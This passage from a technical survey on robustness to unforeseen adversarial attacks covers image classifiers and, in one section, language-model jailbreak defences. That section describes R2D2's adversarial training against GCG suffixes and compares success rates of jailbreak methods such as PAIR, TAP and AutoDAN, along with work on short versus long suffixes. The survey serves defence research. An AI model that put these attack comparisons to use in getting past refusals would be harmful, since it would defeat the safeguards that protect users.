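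$$\text{average: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(\theta, x+\delta_j, y) \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \max_{j}\, L(\theta, x+\delta_j, y)$$

Here δ_j is the change found by attack j. If the losses under three attacks are 0.5, 0.8 and 2.0, average training tries to reduce their mean, 1.1, while worst-case training tries to reduce only the largest, 2.0. Average training suits the goal of high mean accuracy, and worst-case training suits that of high union accuracy. With three attack types, both take about three times as long as training on one.

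Maini and colleagues proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), which combines the attacks in one search. At each step it tries an L∞, an L2 and an L1 move from the current image and keeps whichever gives the highest loss. Worst-case training runs three separate searches and compares only their final results. On CIFAR-10, MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0% over the three distances, compared with 40.6% for average training, 34.9% for worst-case training and 27.5% for the best model trained on a single distance.

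Average and worst-case training were also unreliable. Their order reversed on handwritten digits, where average training reached 34.9%, worst-case training 42.1% and MSD 58.4%. Threshold filters appear to be part of the reason. Tramèr and Boneh found that digit classifiers trained on all three distances also learned such filters, which made them look more robust under gradient attacks than they were.

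MSD's advantage nearly disappeared in a later comparison. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) took a CIFAR-10 classifier already trained on L∞ attacks and trained it with each method for three more passes through the data. All figures except the times are percentages.

| Further training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per pass |
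|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 151 |
| Random | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
| Average | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| Worst case | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 160 |

Every method raised union accuracy from 7.7% to more than 40%, but lowered L∞ accuracy by three to five points and clean accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The differences between methods are small, and those that need the least compute do almost as well as those that need the most.

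Croce and Hein's method, E-AT, alternates between L1 and L∞ attacks and withholds L2. L2 accuracy still rose from 59.8% to 68.1%, slightly more than with worst-case training on all three. Croce and Hein explain this with geometry. If a linear classifier's flat decision boundary lies outside both the L1 and L∞ regions around an image, it also doesn't cross any straight line between them. On the 0–255 scale, with limits of 8 for L∞ and 3,060 for L1, this guarantees resistance to L2 changes of up to about 157. Without the lines between them, the two regions would guarantee only about 56, and the usual L2 limit is 127.5. The result is exact for linear classifiers, and they conjecture that it holds roughly for neural networks.

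Maini and colleagues found something similar when they removed L2 from MSD training on digits. Accuracy fell by only two points under L2 PGD and by one under the other two PGD attacks. Developers can therefore sometimes leave out a known attack and lose little accuracy, though L2 is an easy case because it lies between the two remaining attacks.

Training on more types of pixel attack helps much less against attacks of other kinds. Kang and colleagues trained ImageNet-100 networks on L∞ and L2 attacks together, which took twice the computing power of training on L2 alone. The best average score of these networks on the six withheld ImageNet-UA attacks was 50.9, compared with 50.7 for L2 alone. Networks trained on L∞ and elastic attacks together never scored as high on the elastic attack as networks trained on elastic attacks alone.

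Recent methods have made modest gains. Croce and Hein's largest CIFAR-10 network had a union accuracy of just over 51%. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a network that chooses among several expert components for each image. Its union accuracy over L1, L2 and L∞ was 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100. In the same comparison, MSD, which is seven years older, reached 15.21% and 35.84%, three to four points lower. *S2O* (2026) adds a term based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing multi-attack method, and reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 for two sets of perturbation limits.

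*Generalist++* (2025) reports "union robustness", but defines it as the average of L∞ and L2 accuracy. This average is usually higher than true union accuracy, so the two are not directly comparable. *Auto-ART* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters by testing ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, against several distances. Their average accuracy was 12.3 points below their L∞ accuracy, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below it.

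Adding an attack to the training list can weaken protection the model already had, and a longer, more varied list brings more of these conflicts. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks and measures how training an L∞-robust CIFAR-10 model on one attack changes its robustness to the others. The gains and losses added up to −0.355, a net loss. Training on pixel-distance attacks helped against most "semantic" attacks, which alter properties such as colour, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to pixel changes.

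### R2D2: training a language model on optimised strings

For language models, the best-known example of training on one attack type is R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained it against GCG, a string-optimising attack.

GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack prompt, far too long to start afresh at every training step. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 prompts. At each step it draws eight of them, improves them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. For a prompt x, a target reply t that the attacker wants and a fixed refusal r, the training uses two losses:

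$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\left(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\right), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(r \mid x)$$

where f is the probability that the model gives to a reply. The first loss pushes the model away from the target reply. If the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.30, and if the probability falls to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.11. The second loss pulls the model towards the refusal. A third, ordinary training loss on harmless conversations helps to keep the model useful.

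The next table gives attack success rates in per cent for R2D2, Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat. Zephyr 7B is similar to R2D2 but did not have this training. Meta used more conventional methods to train Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse harmful requests.

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| AutoPrompt (another string optimiser) | 60.5 | 5.5 | 15.3 |
| Zero-shot (a language model writes prompts without feedback) | 60.0 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
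| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| AutoDAN (evolves handwritten jailbreaks) | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 32.9 | 24.3 | 2.7 |
| Few-shot (learns from earlier attempts) | 62.0 | 43.5 | 4.3 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP (like PAIR, but follows several lines of revision) | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

R2D2 resisted string-optimising attacks in general, including GCG. Across the seven in HarmBench, the average success rate fell from 63.0% to 2.7%. Protection was much weaker against attacks that write fluent prompts and revise them. TAP, one such attack, still succeeded 60.8% of the time, six times as often as against Llama 2, although Llama 2 was far more vulnerable to GCG.

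Some of the large drop for jailbreaks written by people can be explained by the model learning to refuse plain harmful requests, rather than by transfer to a very different attack type. Zephyr complied with about 66% of harmful requests that contained no attack, and R2D2 with 14.2%. Comparing R2D2 with the same model after ordinary refusal training would separate the two effects.

R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for a standard chat version of the same base model. Training R2D2 took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

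R2D2's results are hard to compare with those of later defences. GCG, PAIR and TAP adjust their prompts to the model under test, but HarmBench ran the same attacks on every model and did not redesign them to beat R2D2. So although Circuit Breakers, a later defence, failed completely under adaptive attacks, this does not show that it is weaker than R2D2.

Based on these results, Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need several diverse attacks to produce robustness that generalises. This differs from the conclusion used to argue for withholding attack types.

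### What real attackers use

The third premise, that real attackers use other attacks, is well supported for language models. GCG needs the target model's gradients, which users of a closed model do not have. They can still optimise a string on an open model and try it on the closed one, but other methods may work better. In HarmBench, transferred GCG strings succeeded 22.3% of the time against a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, while transferred TAP prompts succeeded 58.5% of the time. An attacker without gradients would have had good reason to choose the kind of attack that R2D2 resists least. People have also found many handwritten jailbreaks for closed models after their release.

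There is less evidence for images. Apart from the ad-blocker example, Kang and colleagues cite demonstrations by researchers, such as misleading eyeglass frames, stickers and 3D-printed objects. These show that other attacks are possible but don't establish that they are common.

Attackers can also combine attacks the developer already knows. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on both L∞ pixel changes and rotations with shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one type for each image. When the attacker could mix them, for example by using half of the permitted rotation and shift with half of the permitted pixel change, accuracy fell to 56.0%.

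Even so, training on both attacks was far better than training on one. A classifier trained only on L∞ changes scored 8.7% when the attacker could choose either attack. When developers can name an attack in advance, training on it is hard to improve on. In the ImageNet-UA tests, the best network for each attack scored above 80 on it, and often above 90. Leaving a known attack out of a deployed model's training therefore makes sense only if including it would weaken the model elsewhere, or if other training already makes the model resistant to it.

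## When robustness carries over to a larger set of attacks: the theory

Training a classifier against pixel changes protects it from warping only if learning to react less to pixel changes also makes it react less to warping. Dai and colleagues worked out conditions for this in their 2022 paper on unforeseen attacks. Generalisation here means robustness to new attack types, not accuracy on ordinary inputs.

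### Source and target threat models

Dai and colleagues call the threat model used in training the source, S, and the attacker's actual threat model the target, T. For an image x, S(x) is the set of altered versions that the source permits. When T lies inside S, the attacker is foreseen and robustness carries over automatically. For example, a classifier that withstands all changes of up to 8 in each pixel value also withstands changes of up to 4.

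An attacker is unforeseen when T strictly contains S, which is narrower than the usual meaning. For a classifier trained on pixel changes, an attacker who can only warp images does not count as unforeseen, because warping cannot make most of the changes in S. Dai and colleagues therefore tested against an attacker who could choose, for each image, between warping it and making any change in S. An attacker is also not unforeseen if the training threat model already covered the test attacks, even if developers never used those attacks by name.

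Earlier theorists had already bounded the sample gap, L_S − L̂_S, which is one of the two parts of the generalisation gap described in the opening section. Dai and colleagues set out to bound the other part, the threat-model gap, L_T − L_S. Any bound on this gap has to depend on T, since an attacker who could replace the whole image would defeat every classifier.

### Variation and the expansion function

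Dai and colleagues treat a network as a feature extractor h followed by a classifier g. They define the variation of h over a threat model N as

$$V(h,N) = \operatorname*{average}_{x}\left[\,\max_{u,\,v\,\in\,N(x)} \lVert h(u)-h(v)\rVert_2\right]$$

For each image, this takes the two permitted versions whose features are furthest apart, and then averages that distance over all images. Their main theorem is

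$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\, V(h,T)$$

where σ limits how fast the output of g can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as that output changes. The proof is short. The gap is the difference in loss between the worst image in T and the worst image in S. Since T contains S, both images are in T, so their features are at most the target variation apart. Multiplying by σ and then by ρ converts that distance into a limit on the difference in loss.

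A developer who does not know T cannot calculate V(h,T). Dai and colleagues get around this with an expansion function s, which satisfies

$$V(h,T) \le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor that training could produce. The function must never decrease, must never fall below its input, and must approach zero as its input does. If such a function exists, the gap is at most ρσ·s(V(h,S)). The developer need not know what s is, because reducing the source variation reduces this limit in any case.

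Suppose an image has two pixels and the features are h(x) = (3x₁, x₂). The source permits L2 changes of up to 0.5. The features of two altered versions of the image are furthest apart when x₁ is raised by 0.5 in one and lowered by 0.5 in the other. The distance between them is then 3, so the source variation is 3. If the target permits changes of up to 1, its variation is 6. Doubling the limit always doubles the variation of linear features, so s(z) = 2z. With ρ and σ both equal to 1, the gap in loss is at most 6.

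If training halves both weights, the source variation falls to 1.5 and the limit on the gap falls to 3, even though the developer has never used the target. This works only if g does not become twice as sensitive to compensate. In their main experiments, Dai and colleagues treat the whole network as h and its logits (raw class scores) as the features, so g cannot change to compensate.

Robustness carries over to a different kind of change only under a further condition. Suppose the source attacker can change only x₁, by up to 0.5, and the target attacker can change both pixels, each by up to 0.5. With features (ax₁, bx₂), the source variation is a and the target variation is √(a² + b²). A network with a = 0.1 and b = 100 has a source variation of 0.1 and a target variation of about 100. Training against the source does not constrain b, so no expansion function exists. If another property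 of the network keeps b below 3a, the target variation is at most 3.2 times the source variation, and robustness can carry over.

Dai and colleagues use such a condition in their theorem for linear features, where they assume a limit on the ratio between the features' largest and smallest stretch across all directions. Then, for any two threat models based on pixel distances such as L1, L2 or L∞, a linear expansion function exists from the first to the union of the two.

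### Why ignorance of the attack guarantees nothing

Ordinary training corresponds to a source that contains only the unaltered image, so the source variation is zero for every network. The target variation can still be large. An expansion function must map zero to zero, but its output must also be at least as large as the target variation, so in general none exists. The exceptions are restricted sets of networks, such as those whose features never change, which are useless as classifiers.

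Not knowing the attack, or not using it, therefore gives a developer no guarantee. Any gain has to come from a constraint on the model that also happens to limit its response to the changes the target attack makes. This weakens the fourth step of the argument for withholding attacks, that a training signal tied to no attack type should carry over better. Such a signal might constrain the model in the right directions, but its generality does not ensure this. The result concerns only guarantees, so a network can still resist some attacks without adversarial training, as ConvNeXt-V2 did in the ImageNet-UA tests.

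### Variation regularisation on CIFAR-10

The theory suggests adding source variation to the ordinary training objective as a penalty:

$$\min_{h,\,g}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)} L\big(g(h(x')),y_i\big) + \lambda \max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)} \lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\right]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. To compute the second, PGD starts from two randomly altered copies of an image and pushes their features as far apart as possible, without using the label. Training then reduces that distance, weighted by λ. If both terms use the same number of search steps, training can take three times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

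Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on one source attack, either L∞ changes of up to 8 or L2 changes of up to 127.5. The target attacks were larger L∞ and L2 changes, spatial warping and recolouring. The table gives accuracies as percentages. In the L∞, L2 and spatial columns, the attacker could use either that attack or the source attack. In the union column, the attacker could use any of these attacks or recolouring.

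| Network and source | λ | Clean | Source attack | L∞ up to 12 | L2 up to 255 | Spatial | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, L∞ | 0 | 82.83 | 47.47 | 28.09 | 24.94 | 4.38 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-18, L∞ | 0.5 | 72.91 | 48.84 | 33.69 | 24.38 | 18.62 | 12.59 |
| ResNet-18, L2 | 0 | 88.49 | 66.65 | 6.44 | 34.72 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-18, L2 | 1 | 85.21 | 67.38 | 13.43 | 40.74 | 34.40 | 11.77 |
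| WideResNet-28-10, L∞ | 0 | 85.93 | 49.86 | 28.73 | 20.89 | 2.28 | 1.10 |
| WideResNet-28-10, L∞ | 0.7 | 72.73 | 49.94 | 35.11 | 22.30 | 25.33 | 14.72 |

Regularisation raised union accuracy in all three comparisons and left accuracy under the source attack about the same or slightly higher. The loss of clean accuracy varied widely. With the L2 source, ResNet-18 gained 11.4 points of union accuracy and lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy. With the L∞ source, it gained 10.1 points and lost 9.9. A weaker penalty gave the WideResNet a better trade-off, with clean accuracy of 83.47% and union accuracy of 9.81% at λ = 0.3. The gains for ResNet-18 were consistent across training runs. Over three runs with the L∞ source, mean union accuracy rose from 2.16% to 13.35%, with standard deviations below one point.

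The regularised models are still weak against an attacker who can choose among all the attacks, since giving every image the same label would score 10%.

Dai and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on all four target attacks, using the worst-case method, and it was more robust than the regularised models. Its union accuracy was 27.23%, compared with 10.58% for regularisation with the L∞ source and 11.27% with L2. Its clean accuracy was also higher than that of the regularised L∞ model, at 77.81% against 72.91%. For the WideResNet, union accuracy was lower after training on all the attacks (4.98%) than after regularisation (13.26%), though this may be because the multi-attack model had shorter training.

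Some of the benefit may come from better robustness to the source attack. When Dai and colleagues trained a classifier on recolouring with a ten-step search, its accuracy was 86.62% under the ten-step attack but 39.11% under a 100-step version. Regularisation raised accuracy under the 100-step attack to 72.92%. The penalty had reduced overfitting to a weak search, which is useful but is not transfer to a larger threat model. Dai and colleagues also combined the penalty with perceptual adversarial training, which the next section covers.

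### How well the theory fits deep networks

Dai and colleagues have not proved that an expansion function exists for deep networks. They looked for one by measuring source and target variation in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each source, taken from 15 training runs. In every L∞ and L2 pairing, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. The small slope is the evidence, because some line will lie above any finite set of such points. A network trained in some other way could still lie above the line. With warping as the source, a single line fitted poorly, because target variation rose much faster when source variation was near zero.

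The bounds on loss are also loose. One unregularised model had a loss of 0.93 against L∞ changes of up to 8. From the measured slope, Dai and colleagues predicted a loss of 12.85 against changes of up to 16, but the actual loss was 2.44. For a regularised model, the prediction was 3.64 and the actual loss was 1.76. The estimate can also be too low. For a regularised model trained on L2, they predicted a loss of 1.16 when the L2 limit doubled, but the actual loss was 1.51. The theory is more useful for justifying the penalty than for predicting how a particular model will perform.

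A tighter theorem replaces target variation with the distance, in feature space, from the most remote image in T to the nearest image in S. In the two-pixel example with L2 limits of 0.5 and 1, this lowers the bound on the gap from 6 to 1.5. A developer cannot use this theorem in training, because calculating the distance requires knowing T.

### Attacks that do not contain one another

The requirement that T contain S excludes most pairs of real attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, removed it. For any two attacks with permitted changes C₁ and C₂, where the first causes the higher loss, they prove that with high probability

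$$L_1 - L_2 \le \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2 + \max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\right) + D$$

Here h gives the logits, M limits how fast the loss changes with them, and D accounts for the error from measuring on only n images. For a loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, D is about 0.014. The theorem requires a loss that is bounded and changes gradually with the logits. The error rate jumps when the predicted label changes, and the usual training loss is unbounded unless the logits are bounded, so neither fully meets these conditions.

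This bound also depends on the unknown attack. Training can directly reduce the source term, but the target term falls only if the two terms are linked in the network.

In the same paper, Dai and colleagues retested variation regularisation with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, using twelve attacks that included the eight core ImageNet-UA attacks. When they trained on L2 attacks, adding the penalty raised average accuracy over the eleven withheld attacks from 41.9% to 47.0%. Warping and recolouring accounted for half of the gain, while accuracy under the glitch attack fell slightly. Union accuracy over all twelve attacks rose from 0.10% to 5.40%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.08% to 89.99%. When they trained on L∞ attacks instead, the penalty raised average accuracy over the withheld attacks only from 48.4% to 50.4%.

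A cruder penalty, which compares each image with a randomly noised copy instead of searching for a worst case, raised union accuracy slightly more, to 6.23% with the L2 source and 8.36% with L∞. But it also cut the L∞ model's accuracy against the attack used in its training from 50.98% to 40.59%, whereas the variation penalty did not reduce that accuracy.

### Short and long jailbreak suffixes

Attacks on language models are a natural example of a small source and a larger target, because attackers can lengthen the string they attach to a harmful request. Optimising long strings during training takes a lot of compute. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied whether training on short strings is enough.

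Their theory concerns a much simpler system, a one-layer linear transformer. It reads N worked examples of a regression problem, each with d features, and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker adds M further examples and alters them. If M_train is the number added in training and M_test the number added in testing, the error after training is at most

$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

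Only the last term depends on the attack lengths. If the training length doubles, the test length can quadruple without increasing that term. Training on longer attacks does not reduce the other terms, so the theorem limits how error grows with attack length but does not guarantee that the error will be small.

Fu and colleagues then trained five language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 120 tokens. Attack success rates rose with the ratio √M_test/M_train, and for GCG the correlation was above 0.7 on every model. Training on 20-token strings reduced the success of attacks up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every experiment.

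The pattern was less consistent for other string-optimising attacks, and the length of the training strings mattered little for PAIR, which rewrites the request in fluent language. On Vicuna-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to between 42% and 55%, with no steady improvement as the strings grew longer. The success rate of DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, fell from 76% to zero once the strings reached 20 tokens. The theory covers neither attack. As with R2D2, which also trained on GCG, the models may have learned to refuse harmful requests more readily overall.

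### Learning when the perturbation set is unknown

A developer who cannot describe the attacker's threat model may still be able to observe attacks. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that can query a perfect attacker. For any classifier and example, this attacker either returns a permitted change that causes an error or confirms that none exists. The paper's simplest algorithm goes through the training examples, updates the classifier after each successful attack, and stops when it completes a full pass without one.

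How much the learner needs depends on the Littlestone dimension of its set of candidate classifiers. This is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner when the learner updates after every mistake and one candidate is always right. Suppose the candidates label numbers as above or below one of 1,024 possible cut-offs. A learner that rules out half of the remaining cut-offs after each mistake makes at most ten mistakes. At most ten attacks can therefore succeed against it, whatever the perturbation set, as long as one of the cut-offs withstands every attack.

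Montasser and colleagues also prove that the learner has to see attacks. In the cut-off example, some attacker can succeed about five times against any learner, even one given the exact distribution of ordinary inputs. More ordinary data cannot replace attacks, because the same data is compatible with many perturbation sets and only attacks show which one applies.

Perfect attackers are rare in practice, since a search such as PGD can miss a damaging change. With an imperfect attacker, the guarantee covers only future attacks by that same attacker, and a stronger one may succeed far more often. Montasser and colleagues leave open when a model can generalise to a test attacker that differs from the training one, which is what withheld attacks are meant to test.

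Learning is easier when the learner has partial knowledge of the possible perturbations. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) assume that the learner knows a collection of possible perturbation sets but not which one the attacker will use. If the learner can also query a perfect attacker, it can learn some sets of classifiers with infinite Littlestone dimension, which is impossible when nothing is known about the perturbations. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) gives an example of a structural assumption that makes learning possible, namely that the candidate perturbation sets form a sequence in which each contains the one before. Lechner and colleagues also show that the learner can learn some sets of classifiers without attack queries, but only if it may decline to label some inputs.

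## Training images against a broad perceptual distance

A developer who does not know what method an attacker will use may still be able to assume that the altered image will look much the same to a person. Laidlaw and colleagues based perceptual adversarial training (PAT) on this assumption. PAT trains a classifier against any change that keeps an image perceptually close to the original, whether the change affects brightness, colour or shape. Generalisation again means robustness to attack types left out of training.

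Ideally, the threat model would contain every change that people cannot notice. Nobody can calculate that set, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximated it with a distance based on a neural network. Even the ideal set would exclude some attacks, such as pasting a bright patch onto a photograph, which is an obvious change but does not alter what the photograph shows.

### How LPIPS compares two images

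The distance is called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It compares the activations that two images produce inside an image network. Each layer of such a network is a grid with a list of activations at every position. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pass both images through the network and record the activations at several layers.
2. Scale the list at each position to length 1.
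3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join all the values for an image x into one long vector, φ(x), and take the L2 distance between the two vectors:

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2$$

Suppose a network has one layer with four positions. At one position, the activations are (3, 4) for the first image and (4, 3) for the second. Scaling turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. If the other three positions match, the LPIPS distance is half that, 0.14. If all four positions differ in the same way, it is 0.28. When LPIPS uses AlexNet, an early image classifier, it compares activations from five layers, and the distance cannot exceed about 3.2.

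LPIPS is useful only if it matches human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers an original image and an altered copy, each for one second with a quarter-second blank between, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three sizes each. Workers called 4.1% of identical pairs different, a rough indication of their error rate.

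An attack's average AlexNet distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of its image pairs that people called different. Even an untrained network's distances matched people's answers better than L2 did. But the correlation is between averages, so LPIPS may be less reliable for a single image. Some of the attacks were fairly easy to see. At the medium sizes used in the ImageNet-100 tests, people noticed 11% of L∞ changes and 12% of L2 changes, but 42% of recolourings.

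### The Lagrangian attack and its fast version

PAT keeps the standard training objective and replaces the pixel limit with an LPIPS limit, ε:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{d(x,\tilde{x})\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y)\right]$$

Finding the inner maximum is harder than with pixel limits. PGD can move a pixel value back to the edge of its range, but no such simple rule brings an image back within an LPIPS limit. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) therefore turns the limit into a penalty:

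$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; \left[M(\tilde{x}, y) - \lambda \max\left(0,\; d(x,\tilde{x}) - \varepsilon\right)\right]$$

M is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, so it is positive when the classifier makes a mistake. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows linearly outside it. If ε is 0.5, λ is 10 and the altered image is at distance 0.7, the penalty is 2. Going that far increases the attack's objective only if it raises M by more than 2.

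LPA adds slight noise to the image and then follows the gradient of this expression. At each step it estimates how fast LPIPS changes in the chosen direction and sets the step size accordingly. If the search ends outside the limit, LPA multiplies λ by ten and continues, for up to five rounds. Finally, it moves any image still outside the limit back inside.

Five rounds per image would make training very slow. PAT therefore trains with Fast-LPA, which runs one round of ten steps and raises λ from 1 to 10 during those steps. Fast-LPA skips the final correction, so some training images end up outside the limit. PAT also attacks only images that the classifier labels correctly, which protects clean accuracy. When Laidlaw and colleagues attacked every CIFAR-10 image, union accuracy rose from 21.9% to 26.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.4% to 74.5%.

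PAT has two variants. Self-bounded PAT measures LPIPS with the classifier it is training, so the distance changes as the classifier learns. Externally bounded PAT uses a separate, fixed network, which is AlexNet in these experiments.

### Results on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10

The next table gives percentage accuracies on ImageNet-100. The union covers the five attacks from L∞ to recolouring, and PAT used none of them in training.

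| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| JPEG | 84.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 74.8 | 0.3 | 21.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| All five, random | 78.6 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
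| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

Self-bounded PAT had a union accuracy of 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training, the best of the other methods. The AlexNet variant had twice the union accuracy of L2 training and slightly higher clean accuracy. Most of the improvement was against the spatial attack, where the L2-trained classifier was weakest.

Laidlaw and colleagues also report mean accuracies against unseen attacks of 46.4% for self-bounded PAT and 31.5% for L2 training, but the two averages cover different attacks. Only the L2 average includes LPA, against which the L2-trained classifier scored 0.5%. Over the four attacks in the union that neither classifier trained on, the averages are 48.6% for PAT and 39.2% for L2 training, a gap of about nine points rather than fifteen.

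On CIFAR-10 there are four test attacks:

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All four, random | 85.2 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 1.2 | 46.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| All four, average | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| All four, worst case | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
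| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

The AlexNet variant of PAT had the highest union accuracy, 27.8%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%. L∞ training had a union accuracy of 1.0% and a clean accuracy of 86.8%, so PAT gained about 27 points of union accuracy and lost about 15 points of clean accuracy.

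The comparison with worst-case training is the best test of whether withholding attacks helps. Worst-case training used all four test attacks and reached a union accuracy of 21.4%. Self-bounded PAT used none of them and reached 21.9% in about a quarter of the training time, though its clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The half-point difference in union accuracy is too small to show that PAT is better, but matching a method that trained on the test attacks is still a strong result. PAT was also four to seven points more accurate under each attack separately. Its union accuracy was hardly higher because its failures under different attacks overlapped less, which spread them over more images.

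Laidlaw and colleagues did not run average or worst-case training on ImageNet-100 because both needed too much compute. They compared PAT with random training instead, which may be an unusually weak baseline. Dai and colleagues' 2025 study of evolving attacks trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on the same four attack types, with a smaller L2 limit. Random training reached a union accuracy of 30.8% and worst-case training 37.4%, much closer together than the 0.7% and 21.4% in the table above. A better random baseline might also have come closer to PAT on ImageNet-100.

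PAT's AlexNet variant reached 64.5% accuracy under the spatial attack, compared with 53.9% for a classifier trained on that attack itself. This advantage seems to come from training on larger image changes. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the spatial attack's size limit in training, accuracy under the original attack rose to 76.1%.

### Were the test attacks really new?

Dai and colleagues object that LPIPS attacks were the strongest of those tested and include a large portion of the others. On this view, PAT had trained on much the same changes as the spatial attack makes, although it had never used that attack itself.

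Laidlaw and colleagues partly agree, since they describe the usual pixel and spatial threat models as nearly subsets of the perceptual one. They also found that LPA fooled a classifier on nearly every image where the L2 or spatial attack did. That comparison covers only which images are vulnerable, so the attacks could still change those images in different ways.

Distance measurements suggest that the training limit did not cover all the test attacks. On CIFAR-10, self-bounded PAT trained with an LPIPS limit of 0.5, but the average test attack had a distance of 0.88, which is 76% over the limit. For the AlexNet variant, the limit was 1 and the average distance was 1.13, or 13% over.

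PAT trained on larger changes than its stated limit suggests, because Fast-LPA can exceed that limit. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a correction that kept every training image within 0.5, union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8%, and the results were close to those of uncorrected training with a limit of 0.4. If the same ratio holds for a limit of 0.5, uncorrected training covers changes up to roughly 0.6, still less than 0.88. PAT therefore seems robust to larger changes than it trained on, but its robustness depends heavily on the size of the training changes.

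A harder test uses attacks that add something visible to the image. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, ran one on ImageNet-100, with most classifiers tuned to a clean accuracy of about 70%. The mean in the table covers the four withheld alterations shown and four others (recolouring, elastic warping, random noise and blur). The last row is their own method.

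| Training | Clean | Spatial | Fog | Gabor | Snow | Mean of eight | Mean without spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
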